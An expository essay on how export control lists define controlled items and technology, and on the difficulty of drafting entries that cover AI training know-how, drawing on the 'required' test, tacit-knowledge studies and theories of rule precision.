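# Defining AI Techniques and Training Know-How in Export Control Lists

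## How a control list describes what it controls

Export controls require people to get a government licence before they send certain goods, software or information abroad, or share certain information with foreign nationals at home. Governments set out what needs a licence in control lists. The lists cover weapons and "dual-use" items, which are civilian products with military uses, such as fast computers, lasers and some chemicals. Governments agree much of the wording internationally. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, agree common entries and then write them into national law.

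Governments now also use export control lists to try to control advanced AI. A list can describe a chip by its speed, but describing the knowledge of how to train an AI model (the methods, settings, data recipes and engineering practice that developers rely on) is a different drafting problem. The way lists describe ordinary things helps explain why.

Three U.S. departments share responsibility for export controls, as Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls*. The State Department licenses weapons, the Treasury runs sanctions, and the Commerce Department handles dual-use items under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security maintains the Export Administration Regulations, which contain the Commerce Control List.

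### The parts of an entry

Entry 4A003, which covers computers, is fairly typical. Its number is an Export Control Classification Number, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains how to read it. The first digit is the category. There are ten categories, from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace and propulsion (9), and 4 is computers. The letter is the product group, and each category has the same five groups. Group A covers finished equipment and its parts, B the machines for making and checking products, C materials, D software and E technology.

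In export law, "technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, whether someone writes it down or passes it on as help and advice. A computer belongs in group A, and the technology for building it belongs in group E. If the last three digits of a classification number are between 000 and 099, national security is the leading reason for control. The final digit is a sequence number.

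Below its number, each entry has a heading, the licence requirements, the licence exceptions and the list of items. The licence requirements give the reasons for control, which for 4A003 are national security, regional stability, crime control and anti-terrorism. Some of these apply to only part of the entry; crime control, for instance, applies to computers for fingerprint equipment. Many reasons correspond to a column in the Commerce Country Chart, a grid with a row for each country, and an X in the relevant cell means the exporter needs a licence. In the Bureau's example, an exporter wants to send an imaginary item worth $10,000 to Chad. Chad has an X in the item's national security column and none under anti-terrorism, so the exporter needs a licence unless an exception applies. The exception for low-value shipments has a $5,000 limit for that entry, so this shipment doesn't qualify and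 the exporter has to check the other exceptions.

An exporter first needs to know whether the entry covers a particular computer. Paragraph b of 4A003, in the Code of Federal Regulations' text of *The Commerce Control List*, covers digital computers with an "Adjusted Peak Performance" above 70 Weighted TeraFLOPS. Adjusted Peak Performance is the entry's control parameter, the measurable property that decides coverage, and is unrelated to the parameters of an AI model. The measure comes from a Wassenaar agreement of December 2005, which the United States adopted the following spring in the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

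A technical note gives the calculation. For each processor, the exporter counts the additions and multiplications on 64-bit or larger numbers that it can perform in one clock cycle, and divides by the length of the cycle to get a rate, R. Each rate then takes a weight, W, of 0.9 for "vector processors", which work on whole rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The sum is the computer's score:

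APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Suppose a machine uses ordinary processors that share memory, each performing 32 such operations per cycle at three billion cycles a second. Each processor then performs 0.096 trillion operations a second and adds 0.0288 to the machine's score. With 2,430 processors, the machine scores 69.98 and falls outside paragraph b. Adding one more raises the score to 70.01 and brings the machine under paragraph b.

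Under a note to the entry, a computer that is essential to a larger piece of equipment, but is not its principal element, takes the control status of that equipment. Another paragraph of the entry covers equipment for linking computers together at high speed, and a note to it excludes internal connections such as backplanes. Entry 4A994 covers computers that fall short of 70, down to 0.0128, for anti-terrorism reasons only. Items that are subject to the regulations but match no entry are labelled EAR99, and most of them can go to most places without a licence.

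Two further entries depend on 4A003. Entry 4D001 covers software "specially designed" or modified for developing or producing the listed computers, and 4E001 covers technology for developing, producing or using them. Neither entry needs to describe the software or information in detail, because each relies on the description of the computer and adds a legal test of how closely the software or information relates to it. The main test is whether the information is "required" for the listed performance.

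### Why drafters prefer a number

A numeric parameter lets an exporter and an official work separately and reach the same answer, because neither has to judge how dangerous a computer is or guess what a buyer intends. The formula's detailed rules also leave less to dispute. The exporter calculates each rate at its theoretical maximum and assumes that operations run simultaneously if the maker claims this in a manual or brochure, so nobody has to run a test or argue over what counts as a realistic workload.

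The AI chip entry, 3A090, works in much the same way. It covers chips with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more. This score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers exactly meets the threshold, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The speed used is the highest the manufacturer claims. The entry also covers chips that score only 1,600 if they fit that performance into roughly 270 square millimetres or less.

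Words such as "specially designed" give less certainty than numerical thresholds. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote in 2026 that some states interpret and apply this phrase more strictly than others, and that exporters and national authorities do not always find it easy to decide whether software meets it. Two officials may disagree in good faith about whether the same product is "specially designed", which is much harder to do about whether 69.98 is below 70.

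Numerical parameters also have weaknesses, and the computer entries show two of them. The first is that a parameter measures only one property. Under the 4A003 formula, a processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers has a rate of zero. A chip built purely for the low-precision arithmetic common in AI would therefore add nothing to a computer's score, however useful it was for training models. The newer formula in 3A090 counts arithmetic at short bit lengths, which the older one misses.

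The other weakness is that someone has to know the number, and a factory that makes chips to another company's design may be unable to confirm how fast they run. The Bureau has therefore added a presumption to 3A090 that any advanced logic chip such a factory exports falls within the entry and is meant for data centres. The factory can rebut this in a few set ways, for example with a datasheet from an approved designer or, in some cases, by attesting that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The entry still requires some judgment, because chips below 4,800 drop out of the main paragraphs if they are not "designed or marketed" for data centres, which can't be decided by formula.

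### How information is exported

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines "export" broadly enough to cover information as well as goods. Sending a file out of the United States is an export, and so is explaining its contents over the telephone to someone abroad. Technology and software are "released" through oral or written exchanges with a foreign person, or through an inspection that actually reveals the technology to that person. Letting a foreign visitor read a design off a whiteboard may therefore be an export, but letting the visitor walk past a closed machine is not.

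The release can also happen within the country. If an engineer in California explains a controlled process to a German colleague at the next desk, the conversation counts as an export to Germany. This is a "deemed export", and its destination is the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Someone who grew up in China and later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. The rule covers source code, the form of a program that people can read, but not object code, the form that machines run. Passing on a password or decryption key needs the same authorisation as passing on the information itself if the sender knows it will lead to an unauthorised release. Sending or storing an unclassified file abroad with end-to-end encryption is not an export, provided the encryption meets set standards and nobody deliberately stores the file in one of a group of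 restricted countries.

A deemed export needs a licence only where an ordinary export of the same information to the same country would need one, so the rule's reach depends on what the list contains. An AI company with a multinational staff would feel the effects of any new technology entry first in its own meetings, code reviews and shared documents.

Two exclusions remove a great deal of information from control. The first covers "published" information, which is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, for example on an open website or at an open conference. The second covers research. The Wassenaar rules generally exempt "basic scientific research", which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* describes as work done mainly to learn fundamental principles and not primarily aimed at a practical goal. US law separately excludes the results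 of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, but a company that keeps such results proprietary loses this exclusion.

### Controls that do not depend on the list

The controls described so far depend on what the item is. Governments also use catch-all controls, which depend on what the recipient will do with an item or who the recipient is, and can apply to unlisted items. Internationally, according to SIPRI, these controls cover unlisted software and technology intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. US catch-all controls are broader. Cremean points out that an unlisted item of US origin is still subject to controls on end uses and end users.

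The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) used both approaches. It placed certain advanced computing chips on the list and imposed an end-use control on items intended for a supercomputer in China. An exporter needs the chip's specifications to comply with the first part and facts about the customer to comply with the second. The exporter may not have those facts, and the customer may have reasons to hide them. A catch-all control therefore saves the drafter from having to describe the item, but the exporter and the official can no longer determine whether the control applies by reading the same datasheet.

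### Where AI stands

The US control list has numbered entries for AI chips, the computers that contain them, and the technology for making both. It covers little of AI beyond hardware. Cremean describes the existing controls on AI software as narrow and aimed at niche, closed products. The most ambitious entry outside hardware covers model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. The Commerce Department created that entry in January 2025 and four months later told its officials not to enforce the rule that established it, as the law firm Akin Gump reported in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. No entry specifically covers the know-how of training a model. An American company's unpublished training method will therefore usually be EAR99, which means that it is not on the list but is within the government's jurisdiction and can be subject to catch-all controls.

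Brockmann writes that existing terms may already cover parts of AI development indirectly, but that many states are unclear about when they do. Algorithms, training data and models can each count as software or as technology. The Wassenaar definition of technical data includes "models", "formulae" and "tables", and could conceivably cover all three. But the information must also be "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance or function. According to SIPRI, basic machine-learning algorithms have so many applications that they would mostly fail this test, even where the finished model is itself a controlled item. Training data is less clear-cut. Raw data enables little, but as developers select, label and structure it, the data set comes to reflect the model's purpose, and a link to a controlled item becomes easier to show. The link is also easier to show when arms producers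 build or commission their own data sets, as they often do. It is hardest to show for off-the-shelf models built for general use, although they too can end up in military systems.

Enforcement adds to the uncertainty. Transfers of algorithms, data and models are almost always intangible, so customs officers have nothing to inspect, and authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics. Some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

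Brockmann names no states on either side of the disagreement and cites no licensing decisions, so the account is better evidence that the terms are ambiguous than of how often governments reach different results. To reduce the ambiguity, Brockmann suggests that states could publish guidance on how they read "required" and "specially designed". They could also add entries for particular sensitive uses, such as facial recognition systems, with parameters in the software and technology controls that make training data and models easier to classify.

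These proposals suit AI built for an identifiable military or security product, because an official can assess how much a data set or model contributes to the listed product. A method for training a better general-purpose model is usually not tied to such a product, so a drafter has to decide what the method would be required for before anyone can assess whether it is "required".

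## Why knowledge of how to train AI is hard to specify

A company's method for training a model is usually spread across several documents and ideas. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, lists what AI companies keep secret about their methods: the design of the model, the sequence of training steps, practical know-how and new research ideas. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. She says such a secret often amounts to a few sentences, perhaps only one, in an internal document or chat message. Researchers also carry these secrets in their heads when they move to another employer or country.

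RAND, a US research organisation, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that drive AI progress. These insights let a developer build a better model with the same resources, or an equally good one with fewer. Because they are spread across code, documentation, messages and people, they are much harder to contain than model weights, which a company can keep in one place and guard.

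### The layers of know-how

Know-how can be sorted roughly into seven layers, which take different forms.

| Layer | What it covers | Where it mostly sits |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The design of the network and how its parts connect | Code |
| Optimiser and settings | The procedure that adjusts the weights during training, and numbers such as the size of each adjustment | Code and configuration files |
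| Data mixture | Which sources to use, in what proportions and order, and what to filter out | Configuration files and documents; the data itself is in separate files |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Simulated tasks that a model practises on, with a way of grading each attempt | Software, often from outside suppliers |
| Large-run engineering | Keeping thousands of chips working together and recovering when something fails | Code, internal guides and memory |
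| Failed experiments | What the developer tried and dropped | Logs, messages and memory |
| Judgement | What to try next, and which results to believe | Mostly memory |

Someone who copies a company's code gets the exact architecture and settings, but not necessarily the reasons for them. For example, a configuration file can set a value to 0.0003 but contain no record that 0.0006 ruined an earlier training run.

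Training data sets are bulkier than training methods, and Toner treats them as a separate kind of trade secret. They include trillions of words of text, examples people have written for training, and rankings of competing answers. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US companies. But the recipe for mixing the data may fit on one page, and a researcher could remember most of it.

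Companies that supply training environments to AI developers also hold some of the know-how. One such environment, a realistic copy of a Slack-style workplace where a model can practise office tasks, costs about $300,000, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Lawfare cites. Developers test their models, find what they still can't do and go back to the supplier for new environments and better grading. Years of this work have concentrated expertise in a few suppliers, and by one industry count four US companies have more than 75 percent of the market. A control that applied only to AI developers would not cover these suppliers.

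### Obstacles to a written description

A chip has a speed before anyone uses it, but a training method has no comparable property to measure. For example, an engineer might tell a colleague to halve the size of each adjustment midway through training. Neither the length of that instruction nor the number in it shows how useful it is. Developers can estimate how much computing a method saves only by training models with and without it.

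The same method can also take several forms on paper. One well-known technique keeps a model's weights small, which helps to stop it from memorising its training data. A developer can add a penalty for large weights to the error that training tries to reduce. Alternatively, the developer can leave the error alone and shrink every weight slightly at each step. Let w be a weight, g the slope of the error with respect to that weight, η the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. In the simplest form of training, the penalty version replaces w with

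w − η(g + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

The right-hand side is the shrinking version. If η is 0.1 and λ is 0.001, the developer multiplies each weight by 0.9999 and then takes the usual step. The two versions produce identical models here, but an entry that covered "adding a penalty for large weights" would, read literally, miss the shrinking version. The drafter can't simply declare the two equivalent, because they give different results with the more elaborate optimisers that developers commonly use for large models. This technique is public, so nobody would try to control it, but a secret one could raise the same difficulty, and an exporter who wanted to avoid the entry would have good reason to look for the other wording.

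Most methods also have harmless uses. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, gives the example of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Developers use it for game-playing programs, robots and recommendation systems, which carry very different risks. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, go further and argue that AI has no distinct software or hardware elements that a government could restrict without impeding ordinary computing. Researchers first developed the neural networks behind current models between the 1960s and the 1980s. They consider data the distinctive part of an AI system and think controls should concentrate on it. Their argument is strong against controls on broad families of techniques, but weaker against a control on a specific unpublished improvement, which may have no use outside AI. Even that improvement could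 be used in a homework tutor as well as a targeting system.

The value of training know-how depends on who receives it. A method for synchronizing 50,000 chips is of little use to a university with 50. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that growth in training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, accounts for most progress at the frontier. Better techniques have their largest effects below the frontier, where they let developers fit existing abilities into smaller and cheaper models. A company with few chips may therefore gain a great deal from a method that a better-equipped rival hardly needs. The study also found that a meaningful part of the efficiency gains is proprietary, so secrecy does protect some of them. A control list can vary its licence requirements by country, but its technical parameters can't account for what each recipient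 already has.

Failed experiments cause a different problem, because their results can also be valuable. Suppose a developer is considering ten changes to its architecture, knows that exactly one of them works, and would have to spend $2 million to test each. A message listing the nine failures would let the developer identify the one that works. In practice nobody knows in advance how many will work, but a recipient who can skip nine tests still saves $18 million. A control list entry covering methods for improving a model would not cover the nine failures, since none of them improves anything. An entry covering all experimental results would include much of what researchers tell each other every day.

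### Skills that nobody has written down

Some know-how may never have been put into words. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied nuclear weapons design, define this "tacit" knowledge as knowledge that nobody has formulated explicitly and perhaps nobody can (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). People therefore cannot pass it on effectively through documents or computer files alone.

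The classic study, *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a new type of high-pressure gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970 after keeping it secret for two years. The device was small, and the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, interviewed their staff, and then visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread.

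Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build one. How many visits they needed depended partly on their existing expertise. One group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

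The laboratories that passed on the technique did not fully understand it. One laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that people at the time thought insignificant, and a visitor noticed this only because of his earlier experience. For another model, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One recipient found the electrodes impossible to make, but another British laboratory filed them roughly to shape from templates and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

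This kind of ignorance makes the "required" test hard to apply. If asked what the laser required, the source laboratories would probably have named the precise machining, which was unimportant, and left out a part that mattered, the transformer. An AI developer may likewise be unsure which of many changes improved its latest model.

Some of the knowledge in Collins's study could have been written down, however. Some authors held details back, and scientists told him that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more. A later article gave scale drawings and even part numbers, and Collins did not yet know whether a laboratory following it would succeed. The study shows that the existing documents were not enough, but it can't show that better ones would have failed.

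Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because governments had strong reasons to record what their designers knew. A chapter of *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), written with Spinardi, draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, but said that the programs left out important physics and that knowing when to trust them took judgement. They considered a prediction of an explosion's energy "pretty good" if it came within 25 percent. A new designer took about five years to become useful. One interviewee had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design and found he could not.

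The history of the first atomic bomb supports the same conclusion. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, its technical staff numbered about 3,000, because tasks that had looked like routine engineering required long research.

Copying the atomic bomb was also slow. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* recounts that Soviet scientists still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Part of the delay came from having to produce plutonium in a country devastated by the war. Missing skills can't be the whole explanation, because Britain also took longer than the original project even though several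 of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

There are other reasons for caution. Weapons designers who expected a ban on testing had an interest in stressing that nothing could replace their judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that later programmes benefit from knowing how hard the task is, that some of the skills can come from civilian nuclear power or other military work, and that there may be a simpler route to a crude weapon. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which a US weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design, but only on paper.

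### How far this applies to software

Training an AI model mostly means running software, which is easier to copy than a laser. A recipient who has the complete training code, settings and data, along with similar chips, can repeat much of the process without machining any parts or understanding why it works. Developers also write a great deal down during ordinary work. According to Toner, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and extracted information about how the company develops its technology, apparently without hiring anyone.

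Nuclear weapons designers also used software, and they still needed judgement. But a nuclear test was expensive, and the explosion destroyed the instruments closest to it. An AI developer can run many small experiments and record almost everything, which makes it easier to turn a hunch into a written result. The difference narrows for the largest training runs, which are too expensive to repeat often. Iraq's weapons programme bought much of the equipment it needed but still had to spend time learning to operate it, which suggests that having the equipment does not remove the need for know-how either.

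AI may itself be causing more tacit knowledge to be written down. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) demonstrates that language models can infer tacit knowledge from what experts do and put it into words that help novices. AI companies also increasingly use their own models to automate research. Models that run experiments need instructions and usually leave logs, so more of the know-how ends up in files that someone could classify or steal.

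Collins remains sceptical about how much of this a machine can absorb. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports that he and a colleague, Thorne, argue that scientists decide which papers to take seriously based on conversations in small, closed groups of experts, which language models cannot currently access. Deciding which experiment to run next at an AI company requires similar judgement. Most likely, code and documents contain most of the knowledge in the table's upper layers, while the engineering of large training runs and judgement still depend heavily on people.

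*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that non-disclosure agreements and trade-secret law may protect specific information, but do not prevent researchers from taking tacit expertise and general insights to their next job. Export law covers advice as well as documents. An official can compare a file with a control list entry before anyone sends it, but a researcher may not know beforehand what a conversation will cover.

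### How to judge a definition

Legal scholars call a definition overinclusive if it covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to regulate, and underinclusive if it misses cases it should cover. A control list entry for all reinforcement learning would be overinclusive, because it would cover programs that play board games. An entry for one company's version might miss a rival's equally powerful one.

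Schuett adds four more requirements: a definition should be precise, understandable, practicable (people can apply it with little effort, using information they normally have) and flexible enough to survive technical change. He concludes that definitions of "AI" fail the most important of the six, and compares three alternatives:

- Definitions by technical approach are precise and easy to apply, but both overinclusive and underinclusive, and nobody knows how long today's approaches will last.
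- Definitions by application avoid overinclusiveness in many cases, but still miss risks that come from how a system works.
- Definitions by capability adapt well to new technology, but a vending machine and an industrial robot can both move physical objects.

Schuett therefore recommends combining elements, for example in a rule covering facial recognition systems that use supervised learning and serve law enforcement. He acknowledges that the scores are his own judgements, and they concern finished AI systems. He thinks it is easy to tell whether a system uses a given approach. This holds for an approach as broad as supervised learning, but it is less convincing for a narrow, unpublished method that an engineer can write in two ways.

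Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) offers a shorter set of tests. A rule is "transparent" if its words mean the same thing to everyone concerned. It is "accessible" if people can apply it to a real case without too much difficulty. It is "congruent" if it produces the results the policymaker wants, and so is neither overinclusive nor underinclusive.

Diver's example is a rule for when airline pilots must stop flying. A rule that retires everyone at sixty is transparent, but it grounds many safe pilots and may let some dangerous ones keep flying. A rule against pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" sounds closer to the purpose, but people will disagree about what it means. A long set of tables covering age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and other factors might be objective and accurate, but would be laborious to use. Adding exceptions doesn't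 solve the problem, because the drafter then has to define who qualifies for them.

With training know-how, regulators face the same choice between a clear rule and one that fits its purpose. An entry for "any file that sets a training step size" would be clear but so broad that it covered student homework. An entry for "information that would significantly advance a rival's AI" would be closer to the purpose, but an engineer could not apply it without knowing what the rival already had. A detailed catalogue of methods might be both clear and closer to the purpose, but it would become unusable if it grew too long.

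Diver also suggests measuring the three qualities by giving hypothetical cases to a sample of the people who must follow the rule, though he warns that the measures would be expensive and imperfect. The rule is transparent if they agree with one another, congruent if they agree with the answers the rulemaker wanted, and accessible if they reach their answers quickly and cheaply. For a control on training know-how, the sample would consist of engineers, company lawyers and licensing officers, and the cases might include a configuration file, a list of failed experiments and an hour's advice to a former colleague. Any drafting device has to be judged on all three qualities and also on Schuett's requirement of flexibility, because training methods, unlike the meaning of a sixtieth birthday, keep changing.

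The quality that should matter most depends on the kind of rule. Diver expects rules against easily concealed conduct to be highly transparent, since that makes them easier to obey and enforce. He expects standards for granting licences to put congruence first, because the officials who use them have to predict the effects of a complex decision. Export controls contain both. Engineers use the entry to decide when to stop and apply for a licence, and it needs to be clear because sending a paragraph of text abroad is easy to conceal. The official deciding on the application can then weigh the recipient's chips, staff and intentions. A somewhat overinclusive entry is therefore acceptable if licences are quick to obtain, but not if every research conversation at a multinational company has to wait for one.

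Diver's analysis also suggests why clear entries may be hard to get. He expects a rulemaking body to use more open-ended wording when it has more participants or their values differ more, because such wording leaves less to agree on. Governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement may use a phrase such as "specially designed" to avoid settling their differences.

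## Clauses covering "technology" for developing a listed item

Control lists usually cover know-how by linking it to a listed product. For entry 4E001, the drafter has to describe only the computers and software. How much of the related information the entry covers depends on a few defined terms.

A list could cover AI training in the same way by describing a type of model. A company would then need a licence to export the training recipe for such a model (its architecture, settings, data mixture and order of training steps) if the recipe met the definitions. The definitions suit manufactured goods, and several fit AI training badly.

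### The legal tests

The basic rule is the General Technology Note, which in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) covers technology that is "required" for the "development", "production" or "use" of a listed item. Each word in quotation marks has its own definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Technology and Software Notes* contain a close US equivalent. The bureau's advisory opinion *Scope of the General Technology Note in the Export Administration Regulations* (2014) confirmed that the "required" test applies to every technology entry on the US list, even where the entry doesn't use the word.

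"Technology" has a broad meaning in export controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement defines it as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product, including technical data and technical assistance. The US definition also once began with "specific information", but it now begins with "information" and adds activities such as installation and repair. An American engineer working abroad can also release technology by applying remembered knowledge, if the work reveals the technology to foreign nationals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2015) describes this as a long-standing interpretation.

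Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that the US definition of "technology" depends on the information's content, not on who or what wrote it, so an AI system's output can be controlled technology. The article argues that the exporter would most plausibly be the company that developed and deployed the system. If training recipes became controlled, a company whose AI system wrote part of one for a foreign engineer might therefore need a licence, just as it would if a colleague had explained it.

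The word "required" narrows these clauses considerably by limiting control to the portion of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding" the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a product that is controlled if it operates at 400 MHz or more. Production technologies A, B and C can reach no more than 399 MHz, so they are not "required". A manufacturer who adds D and E can reach 400 MHz, so D and E are "required".

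US regulations do not define "peculiarly responsible" separately. The fullest explanation is in the definition of "specially designed", which uses the same phrase. A note to that definition refers to a direct causal relationship that is "central or special" and illustrates it with a garage door opener. The opener's signal could set off an explosive charge, but the opener is not specially designed for detonation because it lacks the range and advanced encoding that detonation equipment usually needs.

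The remaining definitions divide a product's life into stages:

| Term | What the definition includes | Nearest equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| "Development" | All stages before serial production, such as design research, testing prototypes and turning design data into a product | Research, small trial runs and perhaps the main training run |
| "Production" | All production stages, such as manufacture, assembly, inspection and testing | Copying the finished model to servers, or perhaps the main training run |
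| "Use" | Operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing | Running the model and fixing faults |

The Wassenaar version of the General Technology Note exempts public information, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. It also exempts the minimum needed to install, operate, maintain or repair an item that is uncontrolled or already has a licence.

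### Applying the tests to a training recipe

Suppose a list covered language models that score 80 or more on a specified test, and a company trains a model that scores 82. Its training recipe uses a published architecture, a common optimiser and a well-known way of filtering web text. It also has two secret parts, an unusual order for presenting the training data and a new way of grading the model's answers during reinforcement learning. Without the two secret parts, the model scores 76.

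The company needs the recipe to develop the model, so the recipe is technology. A, B and C are public, so they are not controlled. D and E take the model from 76 to 82, so both are required, as in the 400 MHz example. The company would need a licence to send either of them to any country that the entry restricts. So far the clause works well, because it separates the secret parts from the ordinary ones without the drafter having to know that D and E existed.

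Suppose the company trains the model again with only A, B and C, but uses five times as much computing power, and the model scores 81. These public methods have now reached the controlled level by themselves, which makes it hard to argue that D and E are peculiarly responsible for it. A developer with less computing power, meanwhile, might use all five parts and score only 60. In the Bureau's example, A, B and C could never get past 399 MHz, but a training recipe has no such fixed ceiling because the result also depends on how much computing power the developer uses. Whether D and E are "required" therefore depends on how much computing power the official assumes, and the definition gives no figure. A drafter could add one, but the entry would then describe a training run as well as a model.

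Methods also interact. If D alone takes the score to 81, and E alone does the same, either is enough and neither is necessary. The Bureau's example does not cover this case. To find out what each part contributes, the company would have to compare combinations of parts, and a recipe with 20 optional parts has 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million. Developers test some combinations on small models, but the results may not hold for a large one, and nobody would repeat a full training run many times to answer a licensing question.

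General methods cause a further difficulty. Suppose E improves every model it is used on, including an uncontrolled homework tutor that scores 30. E's use in the tutor doesn't free it from control, because under the Wassenaar note, required technology stays controlled even when it also applies to an uncontrolled item. The US version refers instead to products "controlled at a lower level", but the US definition of "required" also allows different products to share the same required technology.

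This complicates SIPRI's view that basic machine-learning algorithms would mostly fail the "required" test because they have so many applications. Wide use is best treated as evidence about whether a method causes a high score. If the same algorithm is in a model that scores 30 and one that scores 82, something else probably explains the difference, so SIPRI's conclusion is convincing for the standard algorithms that everyone uses. But wide use does not itself put a method outside the clause, and the conclusion is less secure for a new, secret method that adds a few points to every model.

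### Where "development" ends

"Development" covers everything before serial production. For a car maker, that includes building prototypes, and serial production starts when it goes on to make thousands of cars. An AI company usually carries out one main training run and then copies the resulting file, so it's not obvious where serial production starts.

An official could treat training as the end of development, since the definition of development includes the "process of transforming design data into a product", and treat copying the file as production. Another could regard the training run as production and only the earlier research as development. A third might conclude that a model never reaches serial production, so all work on it is development. These differences matter little if an entry covers both development and production, as 4E001 does for computers. But if an entry covers only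 development, whether the settings for the final training run need a licence could depend on the official's interpretation.

AI companies also keep changing their models after release. Under a note to the US definition of technology, changing an item's design creates a new item, and the information behind the change counts as technology for developing or producing the new item. A model that scored 78 at release could therefore become controlled after further training raised its score to 80, and officials would have to assess the recipe for the extra training separately.

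US regulations distinguish instructions for making an item from knowledge of how it was designed. "Build-to-print technology" is production technology that allows a capable recipient to make something from drawings without learning the design methodology or getting help from the supplier. A training configuration file is similar. An hour with the engineer who chose the settings would reveal much more. But the category covers only production technology, so if training counts as development, the configuration file falls outside it and the regulations no longer distinguish the file from the engineer's knowledge.

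"Use" looks more promising for one type of know-how, the engineering that keeps thousands of chips working together during a long run. The computers may well be listed, and 4E001 covers technology for their use. However, under the Bureau's long-standing policy, information counts as "use" technology only if it covers all six activities in the definition. A guide to running a large cluster would cover operation, maintenance and some repairs, but probably not overhaul or refurbishing. The guide's information would also have to be responsible for the computers' controlled performance, which comes mainly from their processors. A drafter who wanted to cover the guide could name "operation" or "maintenance" separately, as some US entries do.

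### A broad reading and a narrow one

The Bureau once tried to settle what "peculiarly responsible" means. Under its June 2015 proposal, information would have met the test if anyone used it in developing, producing or using an item subject to the regulations, unless one of four exceptions applied. The exceptions covered:

- information that the Commerce Department had ruled was not peculiarly responsible;
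- information identical to that used for a product already in production that was unlisted or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons;
- information developed for general-purpose products;
- information developed in the knowledge that it would also serve unlisted products, or serve only those.

About a dozen commenters objected that the proposed definition would expand the scope of control. According to *Get Ready Here They Come*, an article from the law firm Wiley, the Bureau dropped it from the final rule, reasoning that the definition of "required" already explained the term.

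Under a reading as broad as the abandoned definition, almost everything a company used to train a listed model would be controlled by default, including a script for removing duplicate web pages and an engineer's notes on which chips tend to fail. The company would have to find an exception for each item. It often could, because it would have used the same script for smaller, unlisted models. But a minor tool built only for its largest model might have no exception, however little it contributed.

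Existing US guidance allows a similar result where an entry contains no number. The Bureau's example is an entry for aircraft specially designed "for military use". Any technology peculiar to making such aircraft is "required", regardless of its significance. If a list described "frontier AI models" in words, the same reasoning could cover a script for restarting a training run on 50,000 chips, because nobody trains smaller models that way.

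On the narrow reading, information is "required" only if it takes a model past the controlled level. A company's lawyer could argue that no single method does this, since more computing power would have had the same effect and the methods work only in combination. The clause would then cover almost nothing. Because both readings are arguable, two competent people could apply the clause to the same recipe and reach opposite answers, so it does badly on Diver's test of transparency.

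Exporters have reason to lean towards the broad reading. Just Security notes that civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company can be liable for an honest mistake. Classifying a piece of technical information typically takes an expert hours. A company with thousands of internal documents to classify might decide to restrict all of them, whatever the drafter intended.

### The intrusion software controls

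Governments have already tried to control the know-how behind a type of software. In December 2013 the Wassenaar members agreed to control tools and technology connected with "intrusion software", but later had to rewrite the controls. The term covers software designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products, or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software must also extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside. The definition explicitly excludes several ordinary products, including debuggers and software for tracking lost equipment.

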